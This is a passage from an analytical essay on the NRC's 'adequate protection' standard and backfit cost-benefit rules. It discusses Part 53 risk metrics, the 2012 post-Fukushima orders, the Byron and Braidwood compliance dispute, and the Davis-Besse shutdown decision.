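The goals do affect which backfits go ahead. Under the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines*, the staff screen proposed safety improvements for whole classes of plants by how much they would reduce core damage frequency. A proposal normally goes on to cost-benefit analysis if the reduction is at least 1 in 100,000 a year, and is normally dropped if it is less than 1 in a million. In between, the decision depends partly on how likely the containment is to fail after core damage. If the staff proposed the $10 million cooling system from the earlier example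 for a class of reactors, it would just pass this screen, but it would fail the cost-benefit test if the reduced radiation dose were the only benefit counted.

The screen applies only to improvements beyond adequate protection, so staff who invoke the necessity or redefinition exception skip it. The NRC thus has no number for deciding whether an improvement is optional, although it has a fairly precise one for deciding whether an optional improvement is worth analyzing.

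### The risk limits that Part 53 lost

In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit many kinds of reactor. The agency published those rules, known as Part 53, on March 30, 2026, as *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The rules took effect a month later. Applicants may use Part 53 or the older rules in Parts 50 and 52.

The staff's first public drafts, from late 2020, followed the two tiers of the 1987 decision. "First tier" safety criteria corresponded to adequate protection and included a reference dose of 25 rem for serious accidents. "Second tier" criteria covered further protection, for which the NRC could consider cost, and included the two health objectives as limits on a plant's total risk. The rule's headings would have shown which requirements were needed for adequate protection. UCS had asked for something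 similar in 1988.

The NRC staff dropped the tiers. They later explained that they had made significant changes to the drafts after internal discussions, meetings with outside groups and advice from the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In the 2022 draft, the same part of the rule had one section of criteria for "design basis accidents" and another, 53.220, for other events. Section 53.220(b) kept the health objectives as binding limits, and they were still there when the staff sent the draft to the commissioners in March 2023.

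Commissioner Annie Caputo deleted them. She explained in *Summary of Commissioner Caputo’s Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021* that the paragraph conflicted with the Commission's policy against applying the safety goals to individual plants. She also objected that risk-based limits were inconsistent with the agency's duty to consider cost, which under the Administrative Procedure Act applies to every regulatory action except those necessary for adequate protection.

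Her point about cost depends on whether the limits are part of adequate protection. If a plant must meet them to be adequately safe, the NRC may ignore cost, but it has then defined adequate protection by number, which it has always refused to do. If they go beyond adequate protection, the NRC has to consider cost, and a fixed limit applies in full to every plant, however expensive the last bit of improvement is. The agency cannot easily estimate what it would cost to get an unknown future design from 2.2 in a million to 2 in a million, the way it can estimate the price of a backup pump before requiring one.

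I think her objection proves less than she wanted. The NRC can weigh the cost of a limit when it adopts the limit, as it does with other rules that go beyond the minimum. In 2026, when a commenter argued that section 53.220 violated *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the NRC replied that it had considered costs and benefits in its regulatory analysis of the rule. If that is enough for a requirement without a number, it should also be enough for a numerical limit. Applicants who found the limit too expensive could also have used the older rules. Her policy objection was accurate, but the Commission was free to change its policy.

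The commissioners approved the draft in part in March 2024. The version they released for comment that October, under the NRC's *Issuance of a Federal Register Notice Requesting Comments on Proposed Rule*, had no binding risk numbers. The commissioners told the staff that approval of a risk metric was "not, by itself, an indicator of adequate protection".

In the final text of 53.220(b), the NRC (2026) requires "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy "risk performance objectives". The objectives must be acceptable to the agency and provide "an appropriate level of safety". An applicant may propose its own metric and target. The NRC accepts the 1986 health objectives but does not require them.

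Commenters with very different aims disliked this arrangement. UCS thought such a loose requirement would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. One commenter wanted an "actual number set" for acceptable risk. Another called the provision a "back-door" way of keeping the health objectives after the commissioners had removed them. A fourth thought it incongruous that a measure of a plant's total risk could show an appropriate level of safety yet represent something other than adequate protection.

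The NRC answered that it decides whether a plant is "safe enough" from the rules taken together, not from any single requirement. For the same reason, it refused requests to replace the metric with a duty to "assure adequate protection". It added that the requirements supporting 53.220 both contribute to adequate protection and provide the further safety that section 161 allows. That may be true, but it means one provision now serves both tiers, and readers cannot separate the tiers from its text. The agency dropped the numbers and also the labels used in the 2020 drafts.

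A number may return in practice. One commenter predicted that applicants would fall back on the health objectives because developing a new metric and getting it approved takes years. In August 2026 the NRC issued a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, describing approaches its staff would accept, and took comments until September 21. If most applicants choose the same approved target, it will work much like a standard, but without the legal force of one.

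Even when a regulation contains a number, people can disagree about what it means. Part 53 kept the 25 rem reference dose for design basis accidents. A commenter objected that 25 rem could seriously harm children and pregnant women, and that international bodies recommend reference levels of 2 to 10 rem for the public in an emergency. The NRC replied that the figure is a tool for choosing a plant's design features and that it has never presented 25 rem as an acceptable dose. Engineers may find that distinction obvious, but people living near a reactor could understandably read the number as the amount of radiation the government would let them receive.

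### Frequency thresholds in the 2026 proposal

The NRC proposed another use of numbers in a 553-page package in July 2026, according to Patel (2026) in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. An executive order had directed the agency to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" to focus safety assessments on credible risks. The NRC responded by proposing definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event".

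Design basis events are the failures and hazards that a plant must handle with "safety-related" equipment, which has to meet the strictest quality requirements. Analysts use deliberately pessimistic assumptions when they study these events. For rarer events beyond the design basis, the NRC would accept more realistic analysis and let plants rely on other equipment too. The NRC's main definitions currently include no method for choosing the design basis events. For large water-cooled reactors, the staff take them mostly from a standard list, which fits newer designs poorly.

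The new sorting would depend on the likely frequency of the "initiating event" that starts an accident sequence, such as a broken pipe or the loss of outside power. The NRC chose this over the frequency of the whole sequence, including the failure of each backup, because calculating that frequency usually takes a full risk assessment, which Part 50 does not require.

The proposal puts the thresholds in a draft guide, DG-1454, so the agency could later revise them without amending the regulation. Applicants could justify a different approach without needing an exemption. The comment period closed on August 31, 2026, according to PolicyRisk. SEJ's *A ‘Wholesale Revision’ Of US Nuclear Rules Is On The Table*, published on October 2, 2026, still describes the wider rewrite as a proposal.

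In 2020 the NRC endorsed an industry method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. The method classifies accident sequences expected between once in 100 years and once in 10,000 years as design basis events. It classifies rarer sequences, down to once in 2 million years, as beyond design basis events. These frequencies are for whole accident sequences, so they do not apply directly to initiating events.

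A threshold based on how often an initiating event happens cannot define adequate protection, because an event's frequency is not the risk it creates. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and its backups fail in one of every 100,000 such losses. This would damage the core once in a million years. A flood that happens once in 100,000 years and disables every backup would damage the core ten times as often, even though the flood is 10,000 times rarer than the loss of power.

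The NRC's existing thresholds for natural hazards make more sense as design rules that engineers chose separately for each hazard than as limits of adequate protection. Its guides for tornadoes and hurricanes call for plants to withstand winds expected about once in 10 million years. Its earthquake guide aims to limit the onset of significant damage to important structures to about once in 100,000 years. If each threshold marked the limit of adequate protection, the public would apparently need far more protection from wind than from earthquakes.

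The thresholds could still affect where the legal minimum lies in practice. The NRC acknowledges that applicants using the new definitions might no longer have to consider some events they judge not credible. Existing rules on particular events, such as a complete loss of alternating-current power, would still apply. But applicants would not have to build anything to deal with an event that is no longer in the analysis, and the agency presumes that a plant that follows its rules provides adequate protection.

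If the NRC changed its mind about such an event after licensing a plant, it could not easily use the compliance exception, because the owner would have followed the approved method. It would have to show that the plant was not adequately protected, redefine adequate protection, or put the measure through the cost test. The new definitions would be mandatory only for applications filed at least 180 days after a final rule took effect, though existing owners could adopt them voluntarily.

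### What a number would settle

UCS complained in the 1980s that officials could let cost influence a safety judgment without leaving a trace. A numerical limit would make this harder. If the limit were a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year and the staff estimated a plant's at 3 in 10,000, they could not call the plant adequately protected to avoid an expensive repair without first lowering the estimate, and outside engineers could examine how they had done it.

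Cost could still influence the choice of limit. Commissioners deciding between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 would know roughly how many plants would fail each one. The 1987 decision forbids them to consider the expense, but they could hardly avoid knowing it. They would at least make that choice once, in public, with a record that a court could review, whereas the staff can now make a similar choice plant by plant.

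Designers want a number for a different reason. They need to know what to aim for before they spend money on a license application. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* objects that the new rule's flexibility comes with uncertainty because the rule has no single, transparent standard of acceptable safety. A commenter on the rule warned that the NRC could hold similar applicants to different standards if each proposed its own metric. With a numerical limit, the NRC would hold them to the same standard, provided they calculated their risks in the same way.

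That condition is hard to meet. Suppose analysts' middle estimate of a plant's core damage frequency is 5 in 100,000 a year, and they think there is a 5 percent chance that it is at least ten times higher. If the possible values follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that risk analysts often use, their average is about 13 in 100,000. The plant would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 if the NRC used the middle estimate, but not if it used the average. There is roughly a 30 percent chance that the true frequency exceeds the limit. The NRC would have to specify which statistic counted. It usually uses the average, which is sensitive to the high values that analysts know least about.

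With a fixed limit, the difference between 9 and 11 in 100,000 could decide whether an owner had to spend $100 million, even though the analysis might be too imprecise to distinguish them. The owner would hire experts to support the lower figure. At Davis-Besse, the owner's and the staff's estimates differed by a factor of 100. A fixed limit would have turned the dispute over the boundary into one over reliability data, which would probably have lasted just as long.

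Uncertainty matters much less for a plant that is far from the limit. Several developers of very small reactors expect that no credible accident could expose anyone off the site to 100 rem, the lowest dose at which a 2007 NRC study counted prompt deaths. The NRC accepts that rough or deliberately pessimistic methods may be good enough where the margin is wide. A numerical standard could work well for these reactors. The hard cases are older plants close to the limit, which are the plants the backfit rule mostly concerns.

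Some dangers, such as sabotage, have no usable frequency. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of thousands of pumps, but they can't estimate sabotage this way because saboteurs choose their targets and adapt to defenses. The 1986 goals left sabotage out. An older NRC study of licensing frameworks dealt with uncertainty through "defense in depth," the use of successive barriers and safety margins to limit damage from accidents or deliberate acts. A numerical definition of adequate protection would need a separate standard for security, presumably in words.

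The number would also have to measure the right harm. The health objectives limit the risk to an average person near the plant, regardless of how many people live there. At exactly 2 in a million a year, a plant with 10,000 people within ten miles would cause one expected cancer death every 50 years, while a plant with a million neighbors would cause two every year. Both would meet the objective. Neither objective counts contaminated land or abandoned towns. The Fukushima accident in 2011 caused no known prompt deaths from radiation but forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. A limit on core damage frequency would partly cover such accidents, but it would count a contained meltdown the same as an uncontained one.

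Owners would adjust their behavior to any limit. If the NRC sorted events by frequency, an analyst could split one pipe break into ten breaks in ten sections of pipe, each rare enough to fall below the threshold. DG-1454 is supposed to describe acceptable ways of grouping events, which should help prevent this. Margins are harder to protect. The draft of Part 53 would have required NRC approval for changes that reduced certain safety margins by 25 percent. A commenter warned that a firm threshold could discourage designers from building in or claiming extra margin. The NRC agreed that the figure might cause problems and removed it from the rule.

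Small increases in risk can also add up. Another part of the July 2026 package would let owners use core damage and large release frequencies to show that a change to a plant raises risk too little to need approval. Ten changes that each added 1 in a million to the core damage frequency would together use up a tenth of the benchmark. The NRC would also require each change to preserve safety margins and defense in depth, which suggests it does not consider the frequencies sufficient on their own.

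These objections are strong against a number that decides every case, but weaker against one that only shifts the burden of explanation. The NRC could presume that a plant lacks adequate protection if its estimated risk exceeds a published figure, and require staff who disagree to explain why in writing. Plants below the figure would not be presumed safe, so the NRC could still weigh sabotage, unforeseen hazards and thin margins. An error in the estimate would then require a written explanation from the staff rather than automatically requiring a repair by the owner. These explanations would also create a record of decisions not to act, which the backfit rule does not now require. Owners would probably resist, because a plant that its own regulator presumed unsafe would be hard to defend to its neighbors, even if the staff soon cleared it.

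## Has the NRC used the label to avoid cost-benefit review?

The best evidence on this charge comes from three orders that the NRC issued in March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident. The agency called two of the measures necessary for adequate protection and exempted the third from the backfit rule, so none of them went through the cost test. The commissioners used the label more sparingly than their staff had proposed, which counts against the charge, but the exemption showed that they could avoid the test without the label. A later dispute over the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois concerned another way to avoid the test, the compliance exception, which the NRC has since narrowed.

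### The case against the NRC

Plant owners rely on the NRC's presumption that a plant that follows the rules provides adequate protection. If the agency can set that presumption aside by invoking "adequate protection", a phrase nobody has defined, neither the presumption nor the cost test protects owners much. The officials who want a measure also write the documented evaluation that exempts it from the cost test. An owner who suspects that the measure would have failed the test can't easily prove it, because nobody runs the test under the exception.

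A commenter made this argument against the rule that later made one of the NRC's 2012 orders a permanent regulation. According to the NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment*, the commenter quoted the agency's 1988 explanation that only "significant new information" or a significant gap in the regulations could overcome the presumption. The commenter said the NRC had not met that standard, so it owed the industry a documented analysis showing a substantial increase in safety that justified the cost. The commenter also pointed out that the industry was already voluntarily adding the ability to estimate radiation doses from several damaged reactors or fuel pools at once.

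When the commissioners voted on the first post-Fukushima proposals, the NRC's *Recommended Actions to Be Taken Without Delay* (2011), one of them asked the staff to explain the legal basis for any backfit that the staff could not justify under existing requirements. That December, according to Senator Markey's office, four of the five commissioners thought it premature to decide whether the upgrades were a matter of adequate protection and preferred to judge each one separately. UCS's *NRC's Post-Fukushima Response* complained that this left every proposal to the "whims" of current or future commissioners. Plant owners could have made the same complaint out of concern that commissioners would require too many upgrades rather than too few.

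The NRC had rushed before, after Three Mile Island, when it adopted about 371 new requirements that turned into 13,863 separate work items at the plants. R. W. Borchardt, the Executive Director for Operations, told the commissioners in March 2011 that some of these had been instrumental in improving safety, while others might have been counterproductive.

### How the staff justified the 2012 orders

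In *Proposed Orders and Requests for Information in Response to Lessons Learned*, Borchardt (2012) asked the commissioners on February 17 to approve three orders by March 2, so that the NRC could issue them before the first anniversary of the Fukushima accident. He proposed using the redefinition exception for all three. He wrote that existing rules provided adequate protection through several layers of defense, but that Fukushima had shown that an extreme natural event could challenge every layer. He therefore wanted to raise the level of protection the NRC considered adequate.

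He also said that a similar accident was unlikely in the United States and that the plants posed no imminent threat. The plants would have until the end of 2016 to reach the new level. When he summarized the case for each order, he did not estimate how much it would reduce core damage frequency or what it would cost.

Borchardt gave the commissioners a fallback. If they did not accept that the orders redefined adequate protection, they could exempt the orders from the backfit rule, provided they explained why. An owner could reasonably take this as a sign that the staff had decided on the orders first and looked for a legal basis afterwards. A more innocent explanation is that Congress had told the NRC to meet or beat the staff's schedule, and the staff did not want a disagreement over how to classify the orders to delay the work.

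The commissioners approved all three orders on March 9 but did not accept the staff's legal basis for any of them. The table also includes a 2013 order on vents, which the NRC justified through the usual cost-benefit review.

| Measure | Basis the staff proposed | Basis the commissioners adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation strategies (EA-12-049) | Redefinition exception | Necessity exception |
| Hardened vents (EA-12-050) | Redefinition exception | Necessity exception |
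| Spent fuel pool instruments (EA-12-051) | Redefinition exception | Exemption from the backfit rule |
| Vents that work after core damage (2013) | Cost test | Cost test |

### Mitigation strategies

The first order, the NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012), required every reactor owner to prepare for an event that cut off all alternating-current power and normal access to the river, lake or sea that carries away a plant's heat. Owners had to be able to keep fuel cool at every reactor on the site at the same time. The Federal Register's *Requirements for Mitigation Strategies for Beyond-Design-Basis External Events at Operating Reactor Sites* (2012) sets out three phases, in which operators would start with installed equipment, switch to portable pumps and generators, and finally bring in supplies from elsewhere.

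After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC had required plants to keep portable equipment for large fires and explosions. The new order extended that approach to natural disasters and to emergencies affecting several reactors at once.

Commissioner William Ostendorff agreed that the new orders were a matter of adequate protection but not that the NRC was redefining the term. *Commissioner Ostendorff's Comments on SECY-12-0025* (Ostendorff 2012) argued that the agency had generally redefined adequate protection through rulemaking. When an unexpected event showed that compliance was not enough, it had instead issued orders and relied on the necessity exception. He wrote that the new orders supplement existing requirements and "codify current regulatory expectations" without raising the standard. If the NRC did want to redefine adequate protection, he preferred a rulemaking in which the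 public and the agency's expert advisory committee could comment.

He therefore struck out the draft's statement that the NRC needed to redefine the level of protection and wrote that the measures were "necessary to ensure" it. ANS's *NRC issues first lessons-learned orders* reported the same change in the version the NRC issued. Owners had to provide the same equipment under either wording.

I find Ostendorff's distinction unconvincing. The backfit rule does not make the choice of exception depend on whether the NRC acts by rule or by order, which is a question of procedure. Borchardt also described something close to the NRC's own 1988 account of redefinition. Ostendorff's better argument was the precedent of September 11, because the NRC had justified its orders after the attacks as maintaining adequate protection. But that precedent was open to dispute. UCS reports that the Fukushima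 task force, a group of senior NRC staff, also drew a parallel with the attacks and concluded that the agency should redefine the term.

The necessity exception was also awkward for the NRC to explain, because it implies that plants following the rules fall short of the legal minimum. Yet Ostendorff wrote that he firmly believed American plants were safe, and the owners had until the end of 2016 to comply. The NRC wrote to owners that continued operation posed no imminent risk but that the requirements were "necessary in light of insights gained" from Fukushima. The law allows this, because the 1988 rule dropped the condition that action be urgent. An owner could still ask how a plant can be adequately safe for nearly five years without something necessary for adequate protection.

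Still, the mitigation order is a fairly good use of the label. Commissioner George Apostolakis had told a Senate hearing that the accident was neither unthinkable nor unforeseen, so critics could question how much of the information was new. But the NRC had identified a specific gap, the simultaneous loss of cooling at several reactors, and the presumption of adequate protection was never meant to cover hazards that the rules did not address.

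Chairman Gregory Jaczko gave owners more cause for concern. Jaczko (2012), in *Chairman Jaczko's Comments on SECY-12-0025*, supported all three orders on the basis of adequate protection and wrote that any nuclear accident that harmed the public or the environment was "inherently unacceptable to society". If that were the test, almost any measure that made an accident less likely would be necessary for adequate protection, and few measures would remain subject to the cost test. The D.C. Circuit had held in 1987 that adequate protection is not absolute protection. Jaczko was more moderate about the equipment and thought that reliable commercial-grade products would be sufficient.

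### Hardened vents

The second order, on hardened vents, applied to boiling-water reactors with Mark I and Mark II containments. A hardened vent is a strong pipe that lets operators release steam and gas before the pressure breaks the containment. At Fukushima the operators could not get the vents to work, so the pressure stayed high, which hindered core cooling. Borchardt argued that with backup power or more accessible valves, the operators might have reduced the pressure earlier and used low-pressure sources of water.

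Ostendorff again said that the NRC was writing down what it already expected. He pointed to three decades of experience with these containments and to Generic Letter 89-16, issued in 1989, whose conclusions about vents the agency had never put into its regulations. But that letter encouraged owners to install vents voluntarily, and for 23 years the NRC treated a vent at a Mark I plant as merely desirable. Its 2012 claim that the standard had not changed is therefore harder to accept here than for the mitigation order.

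The NRC had also told UCS in 1988 that it could consider the cost of improving Mark I containments because the plants posed no undue risk overall. By 2012 it held that a reliable vent was necessary regardless of cost. It could say that Fukushima had revealed how badly vents might perform without power. That is a reasonable basis for changing its position, because the evidence concerned the same containment design and identified specific parts that needed to work.

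### Why the pool instruments did not get the label

Reactor operators store used fuel in deep pools of water, which cool it and block its radiation. At Fukushima, workers had moved all the fuel from the Unit 4 reactor into the unit's pool before the earthquake. Operators had no reliable reading of the water level and feared that the pool was boiling dry. Refilling the pools with helicopters, water cannons and concrete-pumping trucks took people and equipment away from other emergencies. Later analysis found that the fuel in the Unit 4 pool had stayed covered with water.

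The staff wanted American plants to install gauges that would show the water level over a much wider range than existing ones did. Ostendorff supported the gauges, arguing from his experience with naval reactors that unreliable instruments confuse and distract operators. But he did not consider the gauges necessary for adequate protection, because he did not believe that the missing instruments had caused any radiological harm at Fukushima, and he expected the mitigation order to reduce the already low risk from fuel pools.

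The cost test would ordinarily have come next, but the staff had not done the analysis. Ostendorff concluded that the only basis left was an "administrative exemption", a decision by the commissioners not to apply the backfit rule. This is not one of the rule's three exceptions. He found one earlier official use, in a 2009 rule on aircraft impacts at new reactors, where the Commission had promised that such exemptions would remain "extremely rare".

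The commissioners took this course in the NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Spent Fuel Pool Instrumentation* (2012). They called the gauges a "substantial increase" in the protection of public health and safety, the first of the two findings that the cost test requires, and supported that finding qualitatively, as NRC policy had allowed since 1993. They did not make the second finding, that the increase justified the cost, and said they lacked the information for a full analysis. They cited the unprecedented accident, Congress's wish for quick action and the broad support for the measure as reasons for going ahead.

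A full analysis would have been difficult because the staff would have had to estimate how often an accident would leave operators unsure about a pool, how often they would then make bad decisions, and how much harm those decisions would do. But owners did not have to submit their plans until February 2013 or finish the work until the end of 2016. The NRC could probably have completed at least a rough analysis while writing guidance for the order, without delaying the gauges much.

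The episode is good evidence against the simple version of the industry's charge. The staff had already drafted a finding on adequate protection, and the commissioners could have signed it. They declined because they did not think it was true, or at least did not think the staff had shown that it was. For an owner, though, the outcome was the same. The NRC imposed a new requirement on a licensed plant without showing that it was worth the money, and did not even have to find that the requirement was necessary for adequate protection.

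Courts generally expect agencies to follow their own regulations, so an owner might have had a reasonable case against the exemption. But suing over a water gauge a year after Fukushima would have been unappealing. A citizens' group, Pilgrim Watch, did challenge the vent and pool orders, but the commissioners upheld a licensing board's refusal to hold a hearing (NRC, 2013).

A critic of the staff's guidance for the gauges later argued that commercial-quality equipment should be enough, partly because the commissioners had refused to label the gauges a matter of adequate protection.

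### The 2013 vent order

On March 19, 2013, the commissioners decided on further requirements for vents and put off a decision on filters, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2012 Commission Papers*. The order that followed in June replaced the 2012 vent order and required vents that would still work after core damage, when the containment might hold hydrogen and hot radioactive gas. The NRC justified this added requirement under the cost test.

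The two orders placed the vent's two functions under different tiers of the statute. Helping operators prevent core damage was part of adequate protection, while the ability to use the vent after core damage was an optional improvement. The distinction is defensible, since the first function stops an accident from becoming severe and the second limits the consequences. It also suggests that the NRC did not automatically apply the label to everything connected with Fukushima.

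In applying the cost test, however, the staff acknowledged that the benefits they could express in dollars did not exceed the costs, and they relied partly on qualitative considerations such as defense in depth. Officials have less reason to misuse the adequate-protection label if the cost test lets them count benefits they can't express in dollars. Owners could answer that a test this flexible doesn't protect them much either.

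### Byron and Braidwood

The NRC staff can also avoid cost-benefit review by using the compliance exception. They need only claim that a plant fails to meet a requirement that already applies to it, not that the plant is unsafe. This is uncontroversial when an owner has left out a pump that the license requires, but much more controversial when the NRC approved the plant's design years ago and now believes that the approval was wrong.

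That was the situation at Byron and Braidwood, which Exelon then owned. Each reactor has a pressurizer, a tank that holds steam above water and keeps the cooling system at the right pressure. Safety valves at the top release steam if the pressure rises too far. If the emergency cooling pumps start by mistake, they can fill the tank with water, and the valves may then have to release water. A valve that stuck open would turn a fairly common fault into a loss-of-coolant accident. NRC requirements do not allow a minor event to escalate in this way. In 2001 and 2004, the NRC had nevertheless accepted Exelon's analysis that the valves could release water safely.

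*Comment on FR Doc # 2020-06081* (Miranda, 2020) gives a detailed chronology. Samuel Miranda, a retired NRC engineer, says he wrote the backfit, so he is not a neutral witness. By his account, in February 2014 a reviewer found errors in the earlier approvals, and on October 9, 2015, the NRC issued the backfit under the compliance exception. Exelon appealed. The Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which had issued the backfit, held a public meeting and rejected the appeal in May 2016.

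Exelon appealed to the Executive Director, then Victor McCree, who appointed a review panel. Miranda notes that the panel reported without holding a public meeting, and that McCree and the panel's chairman had telephoned Exelon's general counsel. McCree granted the appeal on September 15, 2016. He and the panel concluded that the staff's earlier approvals had been reasonable under the standards of the time, and that the exception did not apply when the staff had merely changed their minds about what compliance required.

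This is the clearest support for the charge that the NRC avoided cost-benefit review, because the agency itself found that its staff had misused an exception. But the staff may still have been right about the valves. Miranda reports that they re-examined the test data a year later and had "no confidence" in the premise behind McCree's decision. So the appeal may have corrected a legal error but left an engineering error in place.

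Miranda adds that five other reactors, at Salem, Millstone and Diablo Canyon, had already solved the problem by upgrading a different set of valves. He says these upgrades were quicker and cheaper than Exelon's appeals, though he gives no figures. If he is right about the valves, the owners who fixed the problem paid for the work, while Exelon benefited from the NRC's mistake. Exelon could reply that it had relied on two official approvals, and that the NRC should have to justify reversing them.

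### The narrower exception

In its 2019 directive on backfitting, the NRC largely adopted Exelon's position. The directive limits the compliance exception to plants that fail to meet a known and established standard because of an omission or a mistake of fact. The staff must judge the supposed mistake by the standards and practices in use when the NRC gave its approval. A new interpretation of an old requirement does not qualify. The NRC had described the exception in similar terms in 1985, so the directive partly restored what the agency had originally promised. The directive also added a requirement to give cost some consideration.

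The 2020 draft revision of the NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines* applies the new policy. Miranda quotes its advice that safety significance "can weigh heavily" when the staff want to use the compliance exception, especially if an owner has spent money relying on the NRC's earlier position. The draft also warns that the need for a change may be less obvious after many years of safe operation.

Miranda objects that neither safety significance nor cost should affect whether someone corrects an error. In his view, *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency* did not require the change, because the backfit rule already gave cost enough consideration. He has a point about obvious errors, since an owner who installs the wrong part should not be able to keep it because a replacement is expensive. His argument is weaker where competent engineers could have reached either conclusion, because the "error"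 may then be only a later reviewer's preference.

### Pressure on the other exceptions

Before 2016, an NRC engineer who thought an old approval was unsound might have called the plant noncompliant and ignored the cost of the repair. The compliance exception is now narrower. If the approval was reasonable when the NRC gave it, the engineer must either put the repair through the cost test or argue that the plant lacks adequate protection. An engineer who strongly believes in the repair but expects it to fail the cost test therefore has more reason than before to use the "adequate protection" label.

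There is little sign so far that the NRC has used the label to avoid cost-benefit review. Miranda's chronology lists no new order for Byron and Braidwood after the staff lost confidence in the appeal decision. The Committee to Review Generic Requirements has also had few complex proposals to review lately. The label is awkward for the NRC to use because it suggests that a licensed plant has not been safe enough. I expect the narrower exception leads the staff to drop more measures than they relabel. Miranda also predicted fewer backfits, but because he thought the new guidance made fewer offices responsible for imposing them.

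The staff can also impose new requirements through what the 2019 directive calls "forward fitting". They can do this only when an owner asks for a change to its license. The NRC may then make its approval conditional on the owner meeting a new requirement it did not ask for. Because the owner began the process, this is not a backfit and the cost test does not apply. Under the directive, the condition must be directly connected to the owner's request, and the staff must consider it essential to finding the request acceptable. Owners can appeal, or withdraw the request and carry on as before.

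### How often the NRC has used each exception

The NRC does not appear to have published a running count of its use of any of the exceptions. Allison and colleagues wrote in 1990 that the agency had excused many of its actions since 1985 from cost analysis because they were necessary for adequate protection or compliance, but they gave no number and did not separate the two grounds. By March 2012 the NRC had used the administrative exemption only twice, for the aircraft rule and the pool instruments.

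A full count would show how much the NRC relies on the exceptions, but not whether it uses them to avoid the cost test. That would require knowing how many of the measures would have failed that test. The NRC could estimate their costs and benefits after imposing them, when the estimates could no longer influence the safety finding. The 2012 orders would be a good place to start, because the owners now know what the work cost.

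## Has the NRC withheld the label to spare plant owners expense?

In at least one case, at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant in 2001, NRC officials weighed the owner's costs while deciding whether to issue an order they had described as necessary for adequate protection. Since Fukushima, the agency has declined to require filtered vents, faster removal of used fuel from pools, and preparation for newly calculated floods. Those decisions are evidence that the NRC sets the minimum for adequate protection low, but weaker evidence that it does so to save owners money.

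### Why a refusal leaves little trace

An official who thinks a repair is necessary for adequate protection but too expensive can't lawfully cite its cost as a reason not to require it. The official can spare the owner the expense only by finding that the plant is already safe enough, and the backfit rule doesn't require a written explanation of that finding.

Cost can also stop a proposal before anyone makes a finding. After the D.C. Circuit struck down the first cost test in 1987, UCS's lawyer, Ellyn Weiss, pointed out to a reporter that the staff had applied the test early in their work. She said nobody knew how many proposals "were tossed out before they ever reached the point of formal consideration". NRC's *Receipt of Petition for Director's Decision* (1990) reproduces the article, which a group of Michigan residents had attached to a petition about the Big Rock Point reactor.

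The residents charged that the NRC and the owner, Consumers Power, had used cost-benefit reasoning to put off modern safety standards. They cited the owner's 1981 risk study, which put the core damage frequency at 9.8 in 10,000 a year, nearly ten times the benchmark the NRC now uses. The owner had also calculated that eliminating all the remaining risk would be worth at most about $670,000, of which $600,000 was for workers' radiation exposure in normal operation. An accident at a small plant in a thinly populated area would expose few people, so hardly any repair there would pass a cost-benefit test.

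The petitioners believed that the 1987 decision obliged the NRC to apply its current standards to Big Rock whatever the cost. But the decision covered only adequate protection, so they would have had to show that adequate protection required something the plant lacked, and they could not learn that from the NRC's rules.

Critics can support the charge with evidence of motive, such as a memo or interview in which officials discuss expense while judging safety. They can also point to a serious hazard that the NRC has left to the cost test or to owners' voluntary efforts, which suggests that it has set the standard for adequate protection low. But a low standard doesn't prove that officials meant to spare owners expense, because engineers may honestly think a hazard too remote to matter, and officials who do consider expense may still judge safety correctly.

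### The Davis-Besse shutdown order

In a pressurized-water reactor like Davis-Besse, the control rods enter through tubes called nozzles, which pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran all the way around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could eject the nozzle, and cooling water would escape through the hole. In early 2001, the operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks that had begun to grow around two nozzles.

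That August, the NRC asked the owners of the 12 most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown. By mid-November, every owner except FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, had agreed to the date or obtained an extension. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the plant closed for refueling at the end of March.

The case for an earlier inspection was strong. The same manufacturer had built six other operating reactors, and all six had cracked nozzles. On November 16, the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation sent the Executive Director a draft order to close Davis-Besse by the end of the year. He wrote in his cover memo that "adequate protection of the public health and safety cannot be assured" without the inspections. The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection, and the Executive Director forwarded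 the order to the commissioners on November 21.

The NRC never issued the order. Around November 27, one of the director's senior managers told FirstEnergy's president about it and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on February 16, six weeks earlier than it had planned. Until then, it would run the reactor seven degrees cooler, limit maintenance on backup systems and assign an operator to respond if a nozzle failed.

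Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met the next day and voted twice. Three voted to issue the order rather than accept the offer, and everyone agreed that a nozzle was not likely to fail before February 16. The director then accepted FirstEnergy's offer.

When FirstEnergy inspected the reactor in February, it found cracks in five nozzles. Workers repairing them then discovered that boric acid in the leaking water had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple through six inches of steel, damage nobody at the NRC had been looking for. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to hold pressure, still kept the cooling water in.

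### What the owner's costs had to do with it

Hubert Bell, the NRC's Inspector General, investigated after UCS complained. *Davis-Besse* (Arora, 2013) reprints his December 2002 report, which contains unusually direct evidence of motive. FirstEnergy had told senior officials what an extra shutdown would cost. In November, its president had told the director that closing before February would have a significant impact, and that replacement fuel would be available by then. The director told investigators that the staff should consider the "business case" if they could do so while maintaining safety.

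Cost had also influenced the original deadline. Staff members told Bell's investigators that December 31 had no scientific basis. They had chosen it partly to give owners time to schedule inspections without an undue financial burden. This made the date hard to defend when the commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be safe on December 31 but not a few days later.

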